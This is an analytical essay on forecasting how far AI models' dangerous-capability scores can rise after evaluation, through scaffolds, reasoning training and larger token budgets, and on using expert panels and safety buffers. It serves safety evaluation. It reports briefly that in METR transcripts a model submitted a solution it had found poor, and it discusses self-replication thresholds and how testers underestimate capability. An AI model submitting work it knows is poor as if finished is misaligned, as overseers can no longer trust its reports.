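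Recent forecasts of progress across new models have been too low. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of security tasks the best models could do was doubling every eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's next estimate of the doubling time was about half that. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR makes its six-month extrapolations conditional on the trend holding, and says it cannot rule out a break caused by, for example, an algorithmic breakthrough.

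### A rough test from March 2024

The documented cases allow a crude version of this check. The table lists the cases that were public by the end of March 2024, with one gain for each pair of model and test. The second-to-last entry is METR's own scaffold experiment from that month.

| Model and test | Before → after (%) | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 33.8 → 93.0 | 3.26 |
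| PaLM, GSM8K | 17.9 → 74.4 | 2.59 |
| GPT-3, MultiArith | 8.1 → 47.8 | 2.34 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on maths, GSM8K | 33 → 55 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4, MedQA | 81.4 → 90.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, METR's agent tasks | 30 → 38 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002, CommonsenseQA | 79.5 → 73.5 | 0 (a loss) |

The mean is 1.46 and the standard deviation 1.26. With seven cases, the predictive formula puts the 90% quantile at

1.46 + 1.440 × 1.26 × √(1 + 1/7) ≈ 3.4

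The 10% quantile is below zero, which counts as no gain. The 80% range therefore runs from 0 to 3.4.

Twelve later cases are available for comparison. GPT-4 Turbo gained 3.84 on CyberSecEval 2 (published in June 2024) and 0.61 on the Japanese medical exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.21 on SWE-bench Verified. The four Claude models on CORE-Bench gained 1.59, 0.73, 0.59 and 0, and METR's five comparisons with the developers' own scaffolds count as zero.

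Eleven of the twelve gains fall inside the range, but the range is so wide that almost any gain would. For a model that scores 40%, it covers every final score from 40% to about 95%. The forecast's median, 1.46, was too high. Only two of the twelve gains were above it, when about half should have been, and six were zero.

A forecaster who had used only the two GPT-4 cases, because they were the most recent, would have done better. Their mean is 0.55 and their 90% quantile is 1.56, even with the heavy penalty for having only two cases. Ten of the twelve later gains fall inside this much narrower range, and one of the other two misses it by 0.03. But this choice is easy to make in hindsight. In March 2024 it would have been just as reasonable to think two cases were too few and keep the older ones.

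The later cases are a poor sample. Eleven of them compare two set-ups side by side, so they don't show what a year of outside effort would add to a model. Five come from one organisation, and Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice. The sample also leaves out the largest development of the period.

### The gain from reasoning training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning. If o1 was GPT-4o with this extra training, as many people assume, then in the summer of 2024 further training could have made GPT-4o much more capable than any prompt or scaffold then in use did.

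Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) tried to measure that gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against the compute used to pre-train them (the long first phase of training, on general text). On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the estimated compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

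Each pair depends on a guess about which model was built from which. For instance, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. The Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. This is plausible because Interconnects quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying most of the improvement in that line came in post-training.

The Claude pair also lets us estimate roughly how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. About half the gain was there without it, and the rest came from thinking for longer. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20.

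A tenfold gain would not have surprised a forecaster in early 2024, because the survey by Davidson and colleagues had put the typical enhancement at 5 to 30 times. On the curve for HumanEval, a factor of 10 adds about 1.2 in log-odds, which is inside both of the ranges above. The upper estimate of 100 adds about 2.4, which is inside the wide range but well outside the narrow one. Lifland and colleagues posted a forecast of a tenfold gain each year, which looked too high for other reasons, but six months later a single technique delivered about that much.

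Reasoning helped on a wider range of tests than any earlier enhancement in the record, most of which helped on only one kind. Of the tests Epoch AI had data for, only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and most of the others improved by more than 5 points. Epoch AI warns that tests tend to have answers that are easy to check, which suits reasoning models. Guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction improved little. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the size of the gain on maths would still not have expected a comparable gain on other kinds of test.

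The gain also opened the way to further gains, as companies found they could keep increasing this kind of training. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models arrived. This is progress across new models, so it isn't headroom, but some of it came from further work on existing base models.

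### When further training makes a new model

Early reasoning models are near the record's 10% limit on further training, but could be above or below it. Epoch AI guesses that they used less than 20% more compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Reasoning models did not stay near the limit for long. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until 2024, companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. It cites one estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would reach the 10% limit in four months and match pre-training in eight. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year, because tripling post-training compute would by then nearly triple total compute.

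Applied strictly, the rule admits the first reasoning models at best and excludes their successors. That is right for deciding whether two products are the same model, but wrong for headroom, because it removes the largest known way of improving a finished model from the record just as it becomes important. Headroom already depends on a budget b, which is a better limit on which improvements count than a fixed percentage. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that $2 million of the new post-training on a model with $20 million of pre-training could match a model with $200 million of pre-training and post-training of the older kind. Someone who stole the $20 million model would need the $2 million and the knowledge of how to spend it. A state might have both, but an amateur would have neither. The $2 million excludes the experiments needed to make the method work, which Epoch AI thinks were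 the main obstacle even for OpenAI.

Reasoning training therefore belongs in a prior for well-funded actors who hold the weights, but not in one for people who can only send questions to a company's servers. It should count as one case, because listing o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately would treat a single discovery as three and make such discoveries look more common. One such discovery in the six years since GPT-3 gives a rate of about 17% a year, or 25% with the add-one rule used earlier for zeros. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 10% weight on the vague part of the prior was, if anything, too small.

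Models released since 2025 had reasoning training before their first test. A prior that counts the tenfold gain from that training as still to come will overestimate their remaining gains, unless someone finds another method that works as well.

### The overhang dispute

People had suspected for some time that AI models had large reserves of hidden capability. In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He thought neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of the capabilities they had released.

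In 2025 Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, revived the argument on the discussion forum LessWrong. He said that companies race to build the next model before they understand the current one, so untapped ability accumulates unnoticed. Most of what GPT-3 is now known to do was unknown when it came out. If so, safety policies that wait for a test score to reach a red line are unreliable, because the real capability may be far past the line by then.

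Several commenters disagreed. The one who replied in most detail argued that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning is a thorough method of elicitation. Models should therefore already show most of what they can reach with little effort on the kinds of task they train on. More may be left on messy work whose results are hard to check. As a rough limit there, the commenter suggested assuming that with enough effort a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on trained ones.

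Suppose a model scores 40% on a messy security test and 75% on programming tasks of similar difficulty. The limit on its headroom would be the difference in log-odds, which is 1.50. Unlike the record of past gains, this limit uses evidence about the model in question. The method depends on finding trained tasks of matching difficulty, and the commenter admitted that working out the transfer isn't trivial. It would also have failed in the summer of 2024, when performance on the trained tasks was about to jump. Another participant accepted that a rough limit was useful but thought a strong safety assurance needs much more, because the worry is about unknown causes of a low score.

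A different commenter asked Alfour for one useful thing that current models could do in principle but that nobody was getting them to do. In this commenter's experience, models failed at tasks such as fixing hard bugs because they weren't clever enough, and a better scaffold would not have helped. Alfour listed several techniques (prompting, fine-tuning, scaffolds, sampling and work on models' internals) and argued that in three years people will know far more about using these models, just as they now know more than they did three years ago. He also argued that failing to think of an example today is weak evidence unless one has seriously tried to improve a model and failed. The argument has force, but no result could count against it before the three years are up.

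The same commenter also asked, more usefully, whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's best if people elicited them as well as possible. Researchers could answer that for open models by running the old ones with current methods, though none of the participants produced such a result. The safety argument doesn't require old models to match today's best, because an old model can have dangerous hidden capabilities and still fall short of the newest one.

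Alfour also made a narrower claim, that coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist because scaffolds add a great deal. He thought METR's work either misses what such products can draw out of models and gives false comfort, or does the companies' elicitation for them in public. His critics replied that METR had worked hard on scaffolds in 2024 and gained less from them than OpenAI had from its own training. One critic conceded that reasoning models had revealed an overhang in post-training, but didn't know how much of it remained.

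### Scaffolds since the dispute

The later evidence on scaffolds mostly favours the critics. One of them cited SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4 of 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold. The gap is 0.34 in log-odds, compared with 1.21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier. Some of the apparent shrinkage comes from Pimpale's deliberately simple baseline.

METR's February 2026 comparison bears directly on Alfour's claim. The scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models had no clear advantage over METR's general ones. The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are designed for a person to check in occasionally, but METR's tasks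 run without one. The result is therefore a fair guide to autonomous work but a weaker one to what a skilled person could do with the same model, which is the usual misuse scenario.

The result has other limits. METR expected small changes to the prompts to improve performance moderately. It also thought the GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex better, though probably not by more than a doubling of the time horizon. Its preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in METR's simple loop and GPT-5 in the more elaborate scaffold, so a tester who tried only one setup could still have underestimated a model. Commenters on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post about METR's tests, still maintain that OpenAI's newer models do better in Codex than elsewhere. METR's published comparisons stop at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

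### Larger budgets

By contrast, the headroom from letting a model use more computing on each task has been growing. Alfour's critics had mostly set this aside. One excluded enormous amounts of computing as too inefficient to count, and another guessed that they might bring forward abilities expected in the next 6 to 12 months, but at an impractical price.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from the company Irregular, found that the price was often modest. AISI let models spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a security task, with a tool that summarised earlier work so that it fitted in the model's memory. Older models soon stopped improving as they spent more tokens. Models released from about November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and they solved about 8% of the tasks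 only after spending between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the full budget cost about $10.

AISI's later *More compute, more capability* (2026) expressed the difference in time horizons, meaning the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, took people 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testers who keep their budget fixed therefore miss more capability with each generation, even if they otherwise elicit each model equally well.

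The effect of a larger budget depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the source for much of this analysis, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens on five tests outside security and allowed up to 999 answers per task. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and on TerminalBench, a test of work at the command line. On the medical test HealthBench, every model levelled off within its usual budget. METR's larger budget for Opus 4.5 on software tasks had also made little difference.

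Feedback probably explains part of the difference. In one arm of the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, as it did in all the security runs. METR (2024), by contrast, described its agent tasks as not allowing repeated submissions with feedback. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so the security figures apply better to an attacker than to someone who cannot check the answer.

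Testers need a prior less for this kind of headroom than for the others, because they can predict it from their own results. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, 500 million tokens would raise the rate to about 48%, at perhaps $100 an attempt. If the success rate is still rising when their money runs out, testers can add the extrapolated gain to the demonstrated score and use the record of past gains only for techniques they cannot try.

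## What can expert judgment add where cases are few?

Public scores on dangerous skills are rare, so someone forecasting how much a new model's score on a biology test could rise after release may find one comparable past case or none. In the summer of 2024, no past case resembled reasoning training. Most documented gains also came from small teams spending little, so they are a poor guide to what a state could do with millions of dollars.

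People who work with models know about failed prompts, private scaffolds and half-finished experiments that were never published. Structured expert judgment uses formal procedures to turn that knowledge into probabilities. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain when to use it. They advise against asking experts about anything analysts could measure or already have plenty of data on, and they warn that experts may have no skill at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. The ideal subject is measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans.

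A team could in principle measure a model's headroom at a fixed budget by spending the money. How many people will try to improve the model, and how hard, is a question about behaviour. The question put to experts should therefore state the budget, so that they don't have to guess it.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

American nuclear regulators made the first attempt to standardise expert judgment in 1975 and found that their experts disagreed widely. In 1988 the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to decide which experts to believe, which he later called the classical model. Scientists have since used it to study food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

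Each expert answers two sets of questions. Target questions are those nobody can answer yet. Seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not. For every question, the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, which divide the possible values into four ranges to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

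The organisers then count how many true answers fell in each range. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula for comparing the counts with the probabilities:

2N × Σ sₖ ln( sₖ / pₖ )

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the expert's probability for range k, and sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in that range. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that a draw from that distribution is at least as large as this number. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

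Suppose that, for ten seed questions, the counts in the four ranges are 2, 3, 3 and 2:

20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 6.2, which gives a score of about 0.10

Another expert has counts of 4, 1, 2 and 3:

20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 21.1, which gives a score of about 0.0001

Both experts were overconfident. Their ranges should have missed about one answer in ten, but one expert's missed four and the other's missed seven, and their scores differ a thousandfold. Even the better result is poor, since someone with accurate ranges would miss four or more answers out of ten only about 1% of the time. The formula is more lenient because it tests all four ranges at once and because the chi-square distribution is only approximate with so few questions.

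The best possible score with ten questions is about 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. An overcautious expert whose ranges catch all ten answers, five on each side of the median, still scores 0.55. Calibration alone would therefore let experts do well by giving uselessly wide ranges, and the classical model adds an information score to prevent it:

I = Σ pₖ ln( pₖ / rₖ )

Here rₖ is the share of all plausible values that the expert's kth range covers. By convention, the plausible values run from the lowest quantile that any expert gave to the highest, extended by 10% at each end.

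Suppose two experts forecast the headroom of a model that scores 40%. Both give a median gain of 1.0 in log-odds, but the first expert's 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.2 and 2.5, while the second's are 0.1 and 3.5. The plausible values then run from −0.24 to 3.84, and the information scores are 0.33 for the narrower forecast and 0.13 for the wider one.

Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores. If the narrow forecaster had the counts 2, 3, 3, 2 on the seed questions, and information scores there were similar, the product is 0.10 × 0.33 ≈ 0.034. If the wide forecaster had the counts 1, 4, 4, 1, the product is 0.83 × 0.13 ≈ 0.108, or 76% of the total weight. The analysts then average the two probability distributions using these weights. The chance of a gain above 2.5, which would take the model from 40% to 89%, is 5% for the narrow forecaster, 23% for the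 wide one and 19% in the weighted average.

The last step sets a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. For each possible cut-off, the analysts average the remaining experts' distributions and score that average on the seed questions as if it were an expert. They then choose the cut-off whose average scores best. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists on invasive species in the Great Lakes, only two of whom kept any weight. The equal-weighted average of all nine had a calibration score of 0.044, compared with 0.928 for the average of those two. The median estimates were similar, but the equal-weighted ranges were 34% wider.

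### How well the weights work

There is a strong case for scoring experts rather than relying on their reputations. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 with 320 experts, all established in their fields. Only 87 scored above 0.05 on calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In six panels where experts rated one another, the ratings followed years of experience and publications but not performance on the seed questions. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cited them could also produce averages with very poor calibration.

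It is harder to establish whether performance weights beat a plain average. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they did so in 32 of the same 33 studies, but the weights had been chosen to do well on the questions used to test them. In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions. Answers to the target questions could settle that, but the organisers rarely learn them.

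*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes how other researchers responded by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) applied this method to 49 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in a million.

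The combined score multiplies calibration by information, and the advantage of performance weights came entirely from information. Their mean calibration was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A headroom range that is too narrow does more harm to testers who stop early than one that is too wide, so a team that will act on the 95% quantile has a reason to prefer equal weights, or at least to report both.

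Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating artificial experts who could differ only by chance. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts really are better calibrated than others.

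Ten questions may not be enough to reliably identify the experts who deserve the most weight. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one division of the questions, and seven of these ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on the division. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights. Cooke invented the method and has taken part in most of its validation. Its critics, including the statistician Robert Winkler, still dispute how much better it is than a plain average.

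### Discussion, with or without agreement

Experts can learn from one another, but groups also defer to confident or senior members. Two widely used procedures handle this differently, but in both, the experts first answer privately and then discuss their reasons.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator then helps the group agree on one distribution, which is meant to be what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They then revise their answers privately, and the analysts combine them with a formula. Analysts can use seed questions to weight the final answers in IDEA. A SHELF group could answer seed questions too, but the analysts would have only one set of group answers to score.

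IDEA suits headroom better because disagreement between the experts is useful. Suppose nine people think a model has a 2% chance of crossing a threshold, and a tenth, who has spent a month fine-tuning it, thinks 40%. If the group then agrees on 3%, it loses the most interesting answer. Averaging the separate estimates instead gives 5.8%, and the testers can still ask the tenth expert what to try.

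The formula for combining experts' forecasts also matters. Some statisticians have proposed averaging the experts' quantiles, which is simple and gives narrower ranges. For the two forecasts above, the average of the 95% quantiles is a gain of 3.0, which implies a 5% chance of a larger gain. Averaging the distributions with equal weights raises that chance to nearly 9%. Colson and Cooke found that averaging quantiles substantially reduces performance, and for headroom the error is on the dangerous side because it understates the chance of a large gain.

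### A question about headroom that experts can answer

"How much better could this model get?" has as many answers as there are budgets and dates. A usable version would run roughly as follows, with invented figures:

> Version X of the model solved 40% of 200 security tasks in the attached scaffold, with one attempt per task and up to 5 million tokens. Two experienced engineers from outside the company have until 7 October 2027 to try to improve on this result. They have $50,000 for computing and can use the model only through the company's public service. What percentage of 200 new tasks from the same source will their best method solve under the same limits?

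The answer depends on the engineers' result on new tasks, so they gain nothing by fitting their prompts to the old ones. If that result is below 40%, the headroom is zero. The experts give their three quantiles as percentages, which are easier to think about, and the analysts convert them to log-odds. The analysts need to ask separate questions about someone who has the model's weights and $2 million, and about an attacker who can make a hundred attempts and tell which one worked.

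The organisers should also ask experts for the probability that the score passes the level at which safeguards change. Their quantiles sometimes contradict this probability, and the group can find out why in discussion.

Seed questions should resemble the questions about the new model, but ask about an older model on which someone has already done the elicitation work. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their answers don't predict how well they do in their own field. Published gains also make poor seeds. Qualified panelists are likely to remember that GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2, so a question about that gain would test their memory.

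The best seed questions are about gains that nobody has published. Organisers could re-test open models from 2023 and 2024 with current methods and hold back the results until the experts have answered. A standing panel of models would require the same re-testing, so one project could serve both purposes. Results due out during the study would also work. For example, the Great Lakes experts answered questions about 2006 fishing and tourism figures that the government had not yet released.

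Ten seeds from tests of the same model count for fewer than ten because they are not fully independent, and the same is true of past cases that share a model. A rough correction is to lower N in the calibration formula and keep the proportions the same. If the ten seeds count as only five, the second expert in the example above scores 0.014 instead of 0.0001. The seeds should therefore cover several developers, several kinds of test and at least one case where a serious attempt produced no gain.

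### What panels and surveys on AI have done so far

SaferAI has run the closest exercise to this, though it was not about headroom. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security specialists how much a language model would help a criminal group with one step of an attack on a large company. They told the specialists that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at that step without AI, then showed them five tasks of rising difficulty from the security test Cybench. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task the model could solve.

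Murray's team followed the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The average estimate was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the test.

The estimates come from very few people. Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question, and the team excluded two experts who had misread the question. Opinions still diverged widely. The analysts took a plain average of the estimates and had no seed questions to show whose estimates to trust. They also told the experts that the criminals could use the model in any way, including with tools and a scaffold. Some experts may have assumed that good elicitation would lift the model well above its tested level and included this in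 their estimates, while others may have taken the test result at face value. A separate question about headroom would have revealed this difference.

Scaling this up is difficult. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's later method, reports that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few people know both a field such as biology and how AI systems are built.

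SaferAI uses a language model to simulate the experts. It gives the model a series of expert profiles, has it analyse what a test result implies, collects one probability per profile and averages them. The team checked that the estimates tracked the difficulty of Cybench tasks, rose with the capability of the model in the scenario, moved in the right direction when the attacker or defender became stronger, and followed trends like those of human groups.

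A forecaster could pass all four checks and still be wrong by a factor of ten, because the checks test only whether the answers are consistent and point in the right direction. Workshop participants thought the approach promising but doubted that results from well-defined tasks would carry over to the vaguer questions in AI risk. Ten profiles simulated by one model are also closer to one expert than to ten, and averaging more of them cannot remove an error they all share. Seed questions would work on simulated experts as well as on people, provided the answers became known after the model's training data ended.

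In 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated whether Claude 3 Opus would pass the company's warning thresholds after three more months of work on elicitation and no further pre-training, according to a passage that readers quoted from its evaluation report. They gave the model a 30% chance of passing the threshold for surviving and copying itself without human help, a 30% chance of passing at least one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of passing the threshold for cyberattacks.

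One contributor later said the forecasts were less reliable than they looked. Anthropic was still revising its thresholds, and this person was forecasting the next set of tests, while others may have had the current set in mind. Calibration training had also taught the contributor to avoid very low probabilities, so some of the 5% may reflect that habit.

Anthropic was well placed to check these forecasts, because its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes re-testing its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning. But three forecasts cannot show much. Even if all three probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes independent, there was a 47% chance that the model would pass none of the thresholds.

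Two years later Anthropic relied on staff judgment much more. It surveyed 16 employees about headroom, asking whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests.

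METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. The survey opened by telling staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities they did not expect to see.

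Five of the sixteen respondents first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. Four then said the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered directly. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the alarming answers can only make the result less alarming, even when everyone is honest. METR suggested a larger sample, neutral wording and either a "below 1%" option or a free choice of percentage. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the months of public use.

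### What seed questions cannot check

METR also doubted that staff can judge the limits of elicitation for a model they have barely used. Seed questions would help, since an expert with no feel for how much models improve should do badly on them. Three other weaknesses remain even with good seed questions.

Ten questions cannot test the tail any better than a dozen past cases can. An expert with an accurate 99% quantile and an expert with a far lower one will usually look the same. Experts don't give a 99% quantile in the classical model. The model spreads the remaining 5% of probability evenly between an expert's 95% quantile and the end of the plausible range. For the two forecasts above, the range ended at a gain of 3.84. By coincidence, GPT-4 Turbo gained the same amount on CyberSecEval 2 with one attempt per task, and it gained more with several. The weighted average would have given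 that larger gain a probability of zero. The 10% extension of the range is the analysts' convention and doesn't reflect anyone's opinion about headroom.

It is probably better to ask experts for the probability of events that would cause a very large gain, such as a new training method that works across many kinds of test, or a leak of the model's weights to a capable group. Experts can give reasons for these probabilities, and past frequencies offer a rough check on some of them. If asked directly for a 99.9% quantile, they would give a number with no reason to believe it.

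Experts also share sources. Most people who could sit on a headroom panel have read the same METR posts and used the same scaffolds, and the members of a panel in early 2024 would probably all have missed the effect of reasoning training. Adding members helps little if they think alike. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the main version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert, often because a second opinion would only have diluted the best one. Organisers can look for people whose knowledge comes from different places, including hobbyists who fine-tune open models and security testers who use AI at work. They can also have the experts write down their reasons before the discussion, to show how many independent arguments support ten similar estimates.

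The third weakness is that laboratory staff have a conflict of interest. They know most about a new model, but a finding of high headroom could delay their own product. Seed questions about old models from other companies will not expose this bias, because nobody on the panel has a stake in those answers. Murray's team at least divided colleagues from the same organisation between its two discussion groups. A headroom panel could go further by taking answers anonymously, reporting staff and outsiders separately, and giving outsiders enough time with the model to form their own view. If the two groups differ, their separate estimates are more useful to the reader than the average.

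### Combining experts with past cases without counting them twice

Suppose the data-based prior for a model's gain in log-odds is a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the experts' combined forecast has a mean of 1.0 and the same standard deviation. The model scores 20%, and safeguards change at 60%. Reaching 60% would take a gain of 1.79, which has a 2.4% chance under the data-based prior and a 9% chance under the experts' forecast.

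Multiplying the two curves is the textbook way to combine independent evidence about one quantity. The result has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and the chance of crossing the threshold falls to 1%, below both of the original estimates. This would be right if the experts' knowledge were separate from the record. But if they formed their opinions by reading about the same gains, multiplying counts every shared case twice and makes the forecast more confident without any new evidence.

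Averaging the two distributions avoids this. With equal weights, the chance is about 6%, and the spread reflects the disagreement between them. Shared cases can still bias both distributions in the same direction, but they can't make the average falsely precise.

A better arrangement, where time allows, is to divide the work. The past cases describe what happens if the coming year resembles the past, and the experts estimate the chance that it won't and the gain if it doesn't. This is the mixture borrowed from clinical trials, with the experts' forecast in place of the vague part. If the experts put a 15% chance on a new method of the same importance as reasoning training, and a 40% chance on crossing the threshold if it arrives, the total is

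0.85 × 2.4% + 0.15 × 40% ≈ 8%

Each past case should count only once, either in the data-based prior or in the experts' estimate. If the gain from reasoning training is among the cases behind the 2.4%, the experts should not also raise their 15% because of it. They can't forget it, so the organisers should give them the list of cases already used and ask what their estimate is based on. Alternatively, the organisers can show the experts the full data-based prior, let them adjust it, and use only the adjusted version, so that the data are counted only once. The drawback is that people tend to stay close to the first number they see.

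When the experts and the data-based prior simply disagree, analysts can use the classical model to estimate how much weight each deserves, because it can score anything that produces quantiles. For each seed question, the analysts rebuild the prior without that case or any other from the same AI model, and read off its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The prior then gets a calibration score, an information score and a weight, as each expert does. With ten seed questions the weight will be rough, but if the prior outscores most of the panel, that would be a good reason to ask the experts only the questions that past data cannot settle.

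## How do past gains enter decisions about when to stop testing?

A prior over headroom can help a company set the size of a safety buffer, so that it tightens its safeguards before a model's score reaches the level thought dangerous. It can also help testers decide whether another round of testing is worth the time and money. Some developers have written buffers into their policies, but there is little public evidence that anyone calculated one from past gains.

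### Safety buffers in current policies

METR suggests in its example evaluation protocol that testers add a safety margin for improvements made after the test. The developer may keep improving the model before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders could also improve it, particularly if someone steals the weights. METR ran its 2024 experiment on GPT-4 to get a rough idea of how large these gains might be.

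The experiment supports very different margins for finished and unfinished models. If a score of 60% on some test would be dangerous, a margin equal to METR's scaffold gain (0.36 in log-odds) would trigger safeguards at 51% for a finished product. A margin equal to the gain from OpenAI's training (2.10) would trigger them at 16% for a model not yet trained to follow instructions.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards and included a fixed "6x scaling buffer". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A year after publishing the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it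 had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities grew smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

Anthropic's review gives no reason for choosing a factor of six. The word "scaling" suggests that the buffer was mainly for growth in training, not for better elicitation of a finished model. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a single enhancement was typically equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, so six is near the bottom of that range. Under the invented prior based on twelve past gains, headroom exceeds a factor of six 44% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the buffer would have to be a factor of 43.

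The same review found that some of Anthropic's tests left out basic techniques, such as written-out reasoning and picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a large shortfall to be low. But those techniques produced several of the largest recorded gains, so the buffer may have had to cover known methods as well as future ones.

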